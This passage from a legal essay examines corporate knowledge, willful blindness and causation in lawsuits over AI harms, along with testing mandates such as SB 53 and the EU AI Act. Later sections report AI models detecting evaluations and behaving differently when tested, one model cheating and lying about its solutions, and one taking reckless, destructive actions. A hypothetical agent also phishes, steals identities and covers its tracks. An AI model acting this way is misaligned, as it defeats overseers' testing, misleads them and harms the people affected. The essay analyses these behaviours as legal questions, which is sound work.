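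The D.C. Circuit's objection is strongest when the missing element is a belief. Suppose three teams at an AI developer each use a different method to check a model for a hidden tendency to deceive. All three methods flag the model, but no team hears about the others' results. With the figures from the earlier interpretability example, each team should estimate a 24 percent chance that the model has the tendency. Anyone who read all three reports should estimate about 92 percent, assuming the methods' errors are independent.

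A court that followed *Bank of New England* could treat the developer as knowing all three results. But nobody at the company believes deception is highly probable, and nobody is avoiding the truth. If the court combined the evidence and attributed to the company a belief that no employee held, it would be punishing poor communication as willful blindness.

The D.C. Circuit left plaintiffs an alternative. They may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by showing that a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false. That seems a better rule, because it distinguishes a company that arranged for its teams not to talk to each other from one whose teams just never did.

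The case of the three teams is much easier under negligence law, because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone suspected the truth. The victim can argue that a reasonable developer would have had someone read all the safety reports together, and that this person would have stopped the release. The company can also be liable for an employee's carelessness at work, such as a team leader's failure to pass on a warning.

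Leaders' ignorance can still protect a company from punitive damages, even if the company has to compensate the victims. In California, for example, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it, or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee.

### The board's duty to be told

Corporate law gives directors a separate reason to stay informed. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge considered a settlement between a health care company and shareholders who blamed its directors for not noticing illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for bringing them important information. Delaware's supreme court adopted this duty ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors break it if they make no real attempt to set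 up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a company that made ice cream and little else. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and it had to recall everything it sold. Managers had been receiving alarming test results for some time, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them. The board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report on food safety.

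The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead, although they pointed out that the company had government inspections and safety manuals, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court thought the board of a company that sells only food must itself try to monitor whether the food is safe, so the directors' ignorance was part of the case against them.

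Directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, so an honest attempt at a reporting system usually protects them even if the system is poor. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the people who ate the ice cream.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also sells virtual reality headsets. In September 2025 six current and former employees, represented by Whistleblower Aid (2025), told Congress and two federal agencies that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in the Senate.

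A federal privacy law gives companies a reason not to know about child users. It restricts collecting personal data from children under 13 without parental consent, but it applies to services not aimed at children only if the company has actual knowledge that a user is a child. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage, who led Meta's research on young people in virtual reality, says acknowledging underage users would have obliged Meta to remove them. She says the company purposely avoided gathering data on them and then, in 2023, said it had no record of large numbers of them.

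Savage also says that a company lawyer reviewed all her work and that she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. The *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes similar legal review at every stage of research. Sattizahn says that after an early survey found that harm in virtual reality had caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men, Meta removed the questions about emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" for it to know. He adds that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

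Meta denies wrongdoing. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage's written answers to senators, quotes the company's replies and disputes each one. Meta says that the accusations rest on a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative, that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and that its lawyers advise on studies but do not approve them or edit the results. Savage answers that approved studies do not always take place, and that lawyers repeatedly rejected her colleagues' studies and edited their findings. The number of studies does not settle much, since a company could run 180 studies and still block one likely to produce damaging findings.

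Meta and the researchers also disagree about an interview in Germany. The researchers say Meta made them delete evidence from it that strangers had made sexual advances to a boy under ten. Meta says any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. Savage replies that the law did not apply because the researchers had interviewed the boy's mother, with her consent. Her reading seems too narrow, since European privacy law also covers personal data that someone else provides. But the law would not obviously have stopped Meta from keeping an anonymous note of what the family had reported.

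The evidence against Meta supports some accusations better than others. A letter from a group of senators, released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), cites internal exhibits about a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review of research on topics such as bullying and suicide. The exhibits are good evidence that Meta screened sensitive research. The letter also makes a more serious claim, that Meta's lawyers wanted to avoid actual knowledge of child users, and supports it with one exhibit and one whistleblower's declaration. The senators call this "willful blindness", but this is an accusation, and a court would have to hear Meta's side.

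If the whistleblowers are right, Meta actually knew some facts and may have been willfully blind to others. It already had Sattizahn's survey results on emotional distress, so deleting the questions from later surveys could not undo that knowledge. It may also have known that children were present, which Savage calls common knowledge inside the company. Willful blindness fits best for the question of how many children were being harmed, and how. But it would apply only if a lawyer or manager believed that serious harm was highly probable and blocked the research to avoid confirming it. That person would not need to be an executive, and a court would not need the collective knowledge doctrine, because the researchers had explained their suspicions to the people who reviewed their plans.

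Using contractors might not have helped Meta much either. A contractor who collects reports of harm on a company's behalf may be its agent, and the company could then be treated as knowing what the reports contain.

### When lawyers screen the research

Conversations between a company's lawyers and its researchers may be hard to use in court because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Privilege can hide the best evidence of who suspected what, though it does not stop a court from imputing employees' knowledge to the company. Under the crime-fraud exception, the protection disappears if the client used the advice to further a crime or fraud.

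Judges have disagreed about whether the exception applies to four Meta documents from 2022 and 2023. The documents concern research on teenagers' mental health and exposure to harmful content, not children in virtual reality. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled that Meta could not withhold them in the District of Columbia's consumer protection lawsuit against the company. She wrote in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" parts of their work to reduce its liability, while related lawsuits were already under way. Two of the documents relayed advice to take out material about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use it.

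Williams found probable cause, which was enough to lift the privilege, but she did not find that Meta had committed fraud. She relied on a version of the exception that covers other serious misconduct as well as crime and fraud. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's response that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". In July 2026 the District's highest court declined to intervene, without necessarily agreeing with Williams. Mealey's *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026) quotes the court as finding no "adequate basis" for the special order that Meta wanted.

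A federal court in California read the same four documents and kept them privileged. The court asked whether the lawyers had advised Meta to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It found that some of the proposed changes never happened and that earlier versions of the altered documents still existed. It ordered Meta to hand over those versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed.

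The California ruling makes sense for edited reports, because comparing two drafts reveals the edit. It doesn't help a plaintiff who complains that lawyers prevented a study. A study that never took place has no drafts to compare, and the rules on destroying evidence only require companies to preserve records that already exist. Williams's reasoning might reach that case, since she objected to blocking research as well as to rewriting it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* criticizes her for never identifying an actual crime or fraud. That concern is fair, because companies need honest legal advice about risky research.

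Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over a trial in Oakland of several states' claims against Meta, suggested a simpler approach that August. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which the privilege does not protect. Even when a message is privileged, she said, a researcher may be able to testify about what a report contained before the lawyer asked for changes. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

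### What the verdicts decided

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a lawyer for the state told jurors that young people had lost control of their use of Meta's products and that "Meta knew that and it didn't disclose it" (Fortune, 2026). The jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties (Witness Directory, *Expert Witnesses Shape New Mexico's $953 Million Case Against Meta*, 2026). A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

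The Oakland trial ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states had also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

None of these outcomes decided whether Meta was willfully blind to children in virtual reality. The verdicts concerned its social media platforms, and New Mexico accused it of hiding what it knew, not of avoiding knowledge. The verdicts are still a warning to companies that hope to benefit from screening their research, because although Meta's lawyers may have kept some findings out of its files, enough evidence remained for two juries to rule against it.

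### Measuring what a company could have found out

If a company's knowledge is so hard to locate in particular people, courts could instead ask how easily the company could have found the fact. Perrier (2025) proposes this in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, arguing that a company's databases and AI systems now work as part of its memory. A board that could have found a fact in milliseconds with a search has a weaker excuse than one that would have needed months in an archive.

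Perrier gives each way of finding out a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time needed ÷ reference time)

The reference time is how long a search can reasonably take in the circumstances. The company's score for a fact is the best score that any available method achieves. A court would treat the company as knowing the fact if that score passed a threshold suited to the legal rule. The table gives invented examples, each with a 5 percent error rate.

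| Way of finding out | Score if the reference time is one day | Score if it is eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour database search | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Two-week AI evaluation | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Thirty-day archive search | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The database search does well with either reference time, but changing the reference time alone takes the evaluation from very poor to fairly good. Perrier does not say how a judge should choose the reference time or the threshold. That choice would decide many cases, and it requires the same judgment about reasonable care that juries already make without a formula. Perrier's simulation does not help, because it compares two imaginary companies searching 62 invented documents.

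Perrier keeps the *Global-Tech* definition of willful blindness and treats a company's choice not to run a cheap and reliable check as evidence of it. One of his examples is a calibration check. When an AI system for detecting fraud makes predictions with 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten should be right, and the company can test this by comparing past predictions with what happened. Perrier suggests that refusing to run a simple check like this is a deliberate choice to rely on an unreliable system.

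It might be, but we can't tell from the score. A calibration check is just as easy for a manager who has never doubted the system as for one who is almost sure it is broken, and only the second can be willfully blind. Perrier describes the skipped checks as ones that would "predictably" reveal a model's flaws, which implicitly assumes that the manager expected a bad result. Elsewhere he treats releasing a high-stakes system without any validation as a sign of recklessness. The same missing check could therefore be willful blindness or recklessness, depending on the manager's state of mind.

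His score works better for negligence, where courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out. It can also help prove willful blindness indirectly. If a check would have taken an hour, "we were too busy" is a poor explanation for skipping it, and it becomes more plausible that the company didn't want to know. But a lawyer could make that argument without the score, by telling the jury how long the check would have taken.

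### A safety team that the executives never hear from

Suppose the safety team at a large AI developer thinks it highly probable that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. The executives release the model without hearing about this, and someone carries out such an attack.

The executives' ignorance is no defense to an ordinary negligence claim. The law treats the company as having the safety team's information because spotting such dangers is the team's job. A reasonable developer would also have made sure that this information reached whoever approved the release. The victims would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused their injuries.

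Under a law that requires knowledge, it matters why the executives did not hear the warning. Suppose the team told its manager, who believed the warning and cancelled a test that could confirm it, in order to keep the result off the record. The manager was then willfully blind. An American court could impute that willful blindness to the company, but an English criminal court might not if the manager was too junior. If the warning instead sat in an unread message, the executives were uninformed, and the company looks negligent.

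The hardest case is when executives arranged not to hear about dangers. They might tell the team to report only confirmed dangers and then give it no time to confirm any, or exclude the team's files from the company's internal search. Perrier lists hiding documents from search as a form of willful blindness. But executives who set up such a system before anyone has tested the model may have only a general worry about bad news, not a belief that this model is dangerous. The D.C. Circuit's point about a company's structure would help a plaintiff under the False Claims Act, where recklessness is enough. It would help less under a statute that requires knowledge, unless someone involved had a specific suspicion. The developer may also have an innocent reason to restrict the files, because not every employee should have access to detailed instructions for hacking a hospital.

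A shareholder could argue that dangerous abilities are to this developer what listeria was to Blue Bell. *Marchand* would give that argument decent support if the board had no committee for model safety and never asked for test results. But Delaware courts have been more willing to fault directors for failing to monitor legal compliance than for misjudging business risks, and Blue Bell was subject to detailed food safety rules. The argument would be stronger if the law required the developer to test its models.

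## What an unrun test would have shown, and how a court could tell

Suppose a jury finds that the founder who canceled the two-week hacking evaluation was careless. The patients injured in the hospital attack have not won yet. They must also prove breach causation, meaning that the careless part of the founder's conduct, and not merely her model, caused their injuries. The careless part was leaving out a test, so the jury has to work out what would have happened if she had run it:

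1. Would a reasonable test have revealed the danger?
2. Would the developer then have acted differently, for instance by delaying the release or adding a safeguard?
3. Would that have prevented the injury?

The attack makes the first question a little easier. Before the release, the founder had to consider how likely her model was to be dangerous. By the time of the trial, everyone knows that it was, so the answer depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. On the second question, the patients can cite *The T.J. Hooper*, where Hand asked what prudent masters would have done with the forecast. The third may be the hardest, because the attacker might have tricked the safeguard or switched to a competitor's equally capable model.

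The patients can lose even if the answer to each question is "probably", because they have to show that the whole chain is more likely than not. If the test had a 60 percent chance of revealing the danger, the founder had an 80 percent chance of acting on it, and her response had an 80 percent chance of stopping the attack, the chance that the test would have spared the patients is only 38 percent. If all three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 80 percent for the chain to pass 50 percent. Jurors seldom multiply probabilities like this, but the founder's expert witness can show them the calculation.

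### Why Weil thinks the proof will often fail

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence law will miss many AI harms for this sort of reason. He says in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that a victim will have to identify a practice a reasonable company would have adopted and show that this practice would have prevented the injury. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities, and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. The victims may be unable to prove that any specific precaution would have stopped it.

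AI models add to the difficulty because they are opaque. An engineer can take a failed brake apart, find the crack, and testify that an inspection would have revealed it, but nobody can reliably do the same with a model that gave someone dangerous advice. As Ramakrishnan summarizes Weil's argument, the victim may therefore be unable to connect the advice to the missing test.

Weil has a more radical objection, which concerns breach rather than causation. Training can produce dangerous behavior that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent, and in those cases he thinks there is "no reasonable precaution" for a court to demand. Current law does not treat declining to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of one of his articles. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares the developer to someone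 who runs over a pedestrian in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough.

Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable for some harms. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply to the phishing agent. The agent's victims would have to show that its conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. They would not have to show what a test would have revealed.

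### The overdose, the swimming pool and the missing warning

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often faced gaps like this and have relaxed the rules of proof to fill them.

In February 1989 a naval hospital in Connecticut filled Patricia Zuchowicz's prescription for Danocrine, a drug for endometriosis, at 1,600 milligrams a day, twice the maximum recommended dose. She took that dose for a month and the maximum dose for about two more months. That October, doctors diagnosed her with primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease, and she died in 1991. The government admitted that the prescription was careless but denied that it had caused her illness.

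In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Calabresi (1998) divided causation into two questions. The patient's husband, who had continued her lawsuit, had to show that the drug made her ill and that the overdose in particular was responsible, since a normal dose might have had the same effect. A lung specialist supported the first point by ruling out the other known drug-related causes and noting how soon her symptoms had begun. The second point was harder to show because nobody had formally studied such high doses.

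Judge Guido Calabresi relied on a principle he traced to Cardozo, among others. If an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may conclude that the carelessness caused it. The careless party then has to produce evidence that it did not. In one of Calabresi's examples, a car without lights is in a collision at night. Its driver could try to show that a full moon or bright street lights made the missing lights irrelevant. The government had no such evidence, and the court upheld an award of just over $1 million.

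The canceled hacking evaluation seems to fit this principle. Canceling it was careless because it made the company more likely to release a model that helps attackers, and the model then did help one. A missing test, like missing headlights, deprives people of information they could have used to avoid harm. The founder could object that an overdose makes a drug more harmful, whereas skipping a test does not change the model, but missing headlights do not make a collision more violent either. She would do better to argue that the test would have missed the danger anyway. If it catches only 5 percent of dangerous models, she could say that skipping it made no difference, just as a driver could say that headlights would have made no difference under a full moon.

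California's supreme court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan also cites. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened, so it was unclear whether a lifeguard would have saved them. The court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had made no difference, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A safety evaluation can likewise prevent an injury, and it also leaves a record of what the model could do.

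Courts have made a similar allowance in cases about missing warnings. *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina* (Nichols, 2019) traces this to a Texas case in which a can of freon exploded in a man's hand while he was servicing his car's air conditioner. The manufacturer argued that he would not have read a better warning. The court presumed that he would have read and followed it, but let the manufacturer try to show otherwise, for example by proving that he was drunk or could not read. As New York courts have described the presumption, the defendant must prove that a warning would have been futile. Courts in Nevada and Montana, among others, have not accepted the presumption. Nichols would limit it to cases where the victim has died or otherwise cannot testify.

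A court could similarly presume that a developer would have acted on a bad test result. This would extend the rule, which was originally about what victims would have done. But the founder is in a poor position to object. To rebut the presumption, she would have to testify that she would have released the model even if she had known it could help someone attack a hospital, and that testimony could expose her to punitive damages. The presumption would settle only the second of the three questions.

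Judges have sometimes been even more generous. In a 1962 case that Ramakrishnan cites, a sailor fell overboard, and nobody noticed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search. An appeals court ordered full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would probably have found the sailor alive. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's wrong is clear and the victim has gathered all the evidence they reasonably could. Ramakrishnan adds that jurors usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help with causation.

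These cases seem to conflict with Wagner's account of victims who lose because a company never tested its chemical. One difference is that the lung specialist had already linked Zuchowicz's illness to the drug. Calabresi relaxed only the proof that the overdose was to blame, while many of Wagner's victims cannot show that the product made them ill at all. Relaxing the proof would likewise help the hospital's patients most after they had shown that the attacker used this particular model. They might be able to prove this from the developer's logs if the model ran on the developer's own computers, but there may be no logs if the attacker downloaded a copy.

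### Can releasing a model be the careless act?

Weil's other objection was that a court cannot demand a precaution that does not exist. Ramakrishnan thinks that it can fault the release instead, if the release left a large risk that nobody knew how to remove. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman who was hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. (She lost, because the risk was small.)

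Ramakrishnan also thinks the SUV comparison is misleading. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, so courts do not ask whether a car trip was worthwhile, but society has not accepted the release of AI systems that might do serious harm in ways nobody can predict. AI developers defend themselves by saying they took reasonable precautions, and he found no case in which one argued that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

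Weil and Ramakrishnan may disagree less than they seem to, because Weil is mostly predicting how judges will behave, while Ramakrishnan is mostly describing what the law allows them to do. Ramakrishnan's view is convincing when a model talks a child into suicide. But a judge is less certain to let a jury condemn the release of a model that rarely fails and that millions of people find useful, and might prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

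If releasing the model was itself careless, the questions about the missing test mostly no longer matter, because the attacker would not have had the model without the release. But the patients would then have to prove that no reasonable company would have released it, even after the best available testing. If they argue only that the company released the model untested, the company can reply that it might have run the test, found nothing, and released the same model two weeks later. The jury would then still have to decide what the test would have shown.

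Ramakrishnan proposes another way around the problem, which is to let jurors infer carelessness from a model's behavior alone when that behavior would be plainly wrongful in a person, such as encouraging a user's suicide. He reasons that the company probably either skipped a precaution that would have detected a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This would help families like the Raines more than the hospital's patients, because an honest security engineer might want a model to explain how to break into a network.

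### What current tests find

Developers often describe their tests in a system card, a report they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, covers tests for hacking, help with chemical and biological weapons, and behavior as an agent, among other things. Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known types of chemical or biological weapon, but not with novel ones. A court could use results like these to infer a fair amount about what a developer that skipped similar tests would have found.

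A model's behavior when nobody is checking is harder to establish. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, the company had set aside 24 hours for testing before its own staff could use the model as an agent. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with its developer's, but did not catch its most concerning behaviors. Another developer that had skipped a similar one-day check could cite this result as evidence that the check would have made no difference. The result would be much less persuasive as an argument against longer testing.

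Interpretability sometimes reveals what a model's behavior does not. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence would help a victim because it makes an innocent mistake by the model less likely, but it does not show that the developer could have predicted any particular injury.

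Developers also revise their conclusions. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low. It said incidents involving models' behavior in hacking evaluations had made it less certain. A court should hold a developer to what a reasonable company could have concluded on the day of release, which may differ from what it could have concluded a few months later.

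### Models that know they are being tested

A test may also find no problem because the model recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models.

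Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test but not whether they then behave differently. The evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous researcher, describes giving Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The researcher calls the work very tentative.

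In a review of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent or less for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic does not report how much or in which direction this changed the model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found little change in what reasoning models do when they say they are being tested. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

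Even if a model behaves better during tests, a developer may still catch it by testing more. If the model takes a shortcut in 7 percent of test attempts, a developer has a 77 percent chance of seeing at least one in 20 independent attempts. Rare behavior is harder to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 real conversations, but only once in every 5,000 when it recognizes a test. A developer that runs 1,000 test conversations has an 18 percent chance of seeing the behavior if the model recognizes them all as tests, compared with 63 percent if it recognizes none. The testers also have to recognize what they see. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating, but then looked more closely and found that the model had been lying about its solutions.

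Perversely, the better a model is at behaving well during tests, the easier it can be for a careless developer to argue in court that the test it skipped would have found nothing. But this argument could backfire, because a developer that says tests cannot be trusted to find the danger has to explain why it was reasonable to release the model at all.

### Neurons and novices

Interpretability might eventually reveal dangers that a model hides during tests. Models consist of huge numbers of simple units called neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the standard view that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts and is therefore hard to read. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The next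 month, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings hold up for other models, examining a model's internals may become much easier. But knowing what most neurons do would not by itself provide a test for deception, which could involve many neurons that each have an ordinary function. A victim would still need evidence that someone who examined the neurons would have recognized the danger, and evidence of how often such an examination raises false alarms.

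An expensive inquiry can also be inconclusive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI assistance made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A developer that had released a similar model in 2025 without such a trial would have a good argument that running one would not have changed its decision.

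That does not prove the models were harmless, since a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose one novice in 20 could complete a set of tasks alone, and a model doubled this to one in ten. A trial with about 76 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a fifth of the time. But breach causation depends on what the developer would have learned from the trial, not on facts the trial would have missed. An inconclusive trial would have given the developer little reason to hold the model back, unless a careful developer would have wanted positive evidence of safety before releasing it.

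### What a court could impute

How much a court can treat a developer as knowing depends partly on how established the missing test was.

| The missing test | Example | Was skipping it careless? | What a court could impute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals already run it | A simulated attack on a hospital network | Usually, for a powerful general-purpose model | The bad result, if the test reliably catches such models |
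| Feasible but unusual | Hundreds of long simulated conversations with a distressed user | Depends on the cost and on any warnings | The result that a test of reasonable size would probably have given |
| Still in research | Reading neurons for signs of deception | Rarely | Probably not the result, but perhaps an awareness that ordinary tests miss some dangers |

Tests that rivals already run help the victim's case most. Rivals' use of a test suggests that a reasonable developer would run it too, and their published results help show what it catches.

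An unusual test may still be part of reasonable care, as the radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*. But Judge Hand knew what forecasts the tugs would have received by radio, whereas a test that few companies have run may have no past results to consult, so the victim will often need someone to run it now.

The date matters a great deal when a test relies on research methods. If a company released a model in the summer of 2026, before Cammarata's article came out, most experts would have told it that individual neurons were hard to interpret. It would be unfair to impute to the company what only later methods could reveal, though a European court applying the new Directive may be less forgiving if the knowledge needed to find the defect was already accessible. The company could still have known that its usual tests had blind spots, which is relevant to whether it should have released the model.

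### Running the test after the injury

Courts can sometimes find out what a missing test would have shown. A stored copy of an AI model does not degrade, so experts can run the test on the same model that the attacker used. The chemical companies Wagner discusses could also test their products late, but a long-term animal study took years, while the founder's hacking evaluation would take two weeks.

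The retest should help the jury decide whether a reasonable evaluation before the release would have revealed the danger, not just whether the model was dangerous. Suppose experts have the model attempt a simulated hospital attack 1,000 times and it succeeds 20 times, or 2 percent of the time. If a reasonable evaluation would have included 50 attempts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one would have succeeded. With 30 attempts, the chance is 45 percent. The case could therefore depend on how many attempts a careful developer would have made, and on whether one success would have been enough to delay the release.

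Hindsight can also distort a retest because experts who know how the attack happened can design a test around it, or keep trying new tests until one produces an alarming result. The experts should choose tests that a reasonable developer could have run at the time, and commit to them before seeing any results. They should also use the instructions, tools and safeguards the model had at release, since changing any of these can change how it behaves.

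It is harder to tell what an unrun test would have shown if the model recognizes tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Experts who did this in a retest might learn how the model really behaved after its release. But they would not learn what an ordinary test would have shown the developer, because the model might have recognized that test and behaved well.

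A federal judge would also have to decide whether the jury may hear about the retest. In *Zuchowicz*, Calabresi listed the main factors, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether experts generally accept it. A standard hacking evaluation should do fairly well by these criteria, but a new way of reading neurons might not, even if it turns out to be correct.

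The victim will usually need the developer's cooperation or a court order to get access to a model that the public cannot download. The developer may want to keep a copy because a clean retest would be good evidence that the missing evaluation would have made no difference. If it deletes the model once it expects a lawsuit, it may be destroying evidence. The rules against destroying evidence can protect the model, even though they cannot make up for a study that was never run. A judge who finds that the developer deleted the model to keep it out of the case could allow the jury to assume that the retest would have gone badly for the developer.

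## Whether compulsory testing removes the option of ignorance

If the law had made the founder run her hacking evaluation, nobody would need to reconstruct its result after the attack. Ramakrishnan calls for such rules, with government bodies or neutral outside experts ensuring that developers investigate the risks. Several exist as of December 2026, but only the European Union's plainly orders developers to test.

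### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers can be fined for breaking their own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 puts the maximum fine at $1 million.

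New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), mostly follows California's law, but developers must describe their methods "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

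Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law left them out.

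The EU's AI Act applies to more models. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke dangerous behavior. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, so sincere ignorance may not excuse them.

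The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised to hire an auditor by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

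| Rule | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the results | What follows from not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer, in its own framework | The public sees summaries; the state gets confidential summaries about internal use of models | A fine of up to $1 million if the framework promised the test |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The developer, in its own framework | Much the same as in California | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, on the same condition |
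| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, but with state-of-the-art methods; the Commission can also run its own tests | The Commission's AI Office, on request | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company | Its auditor and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |

### What a developer can leave unasked

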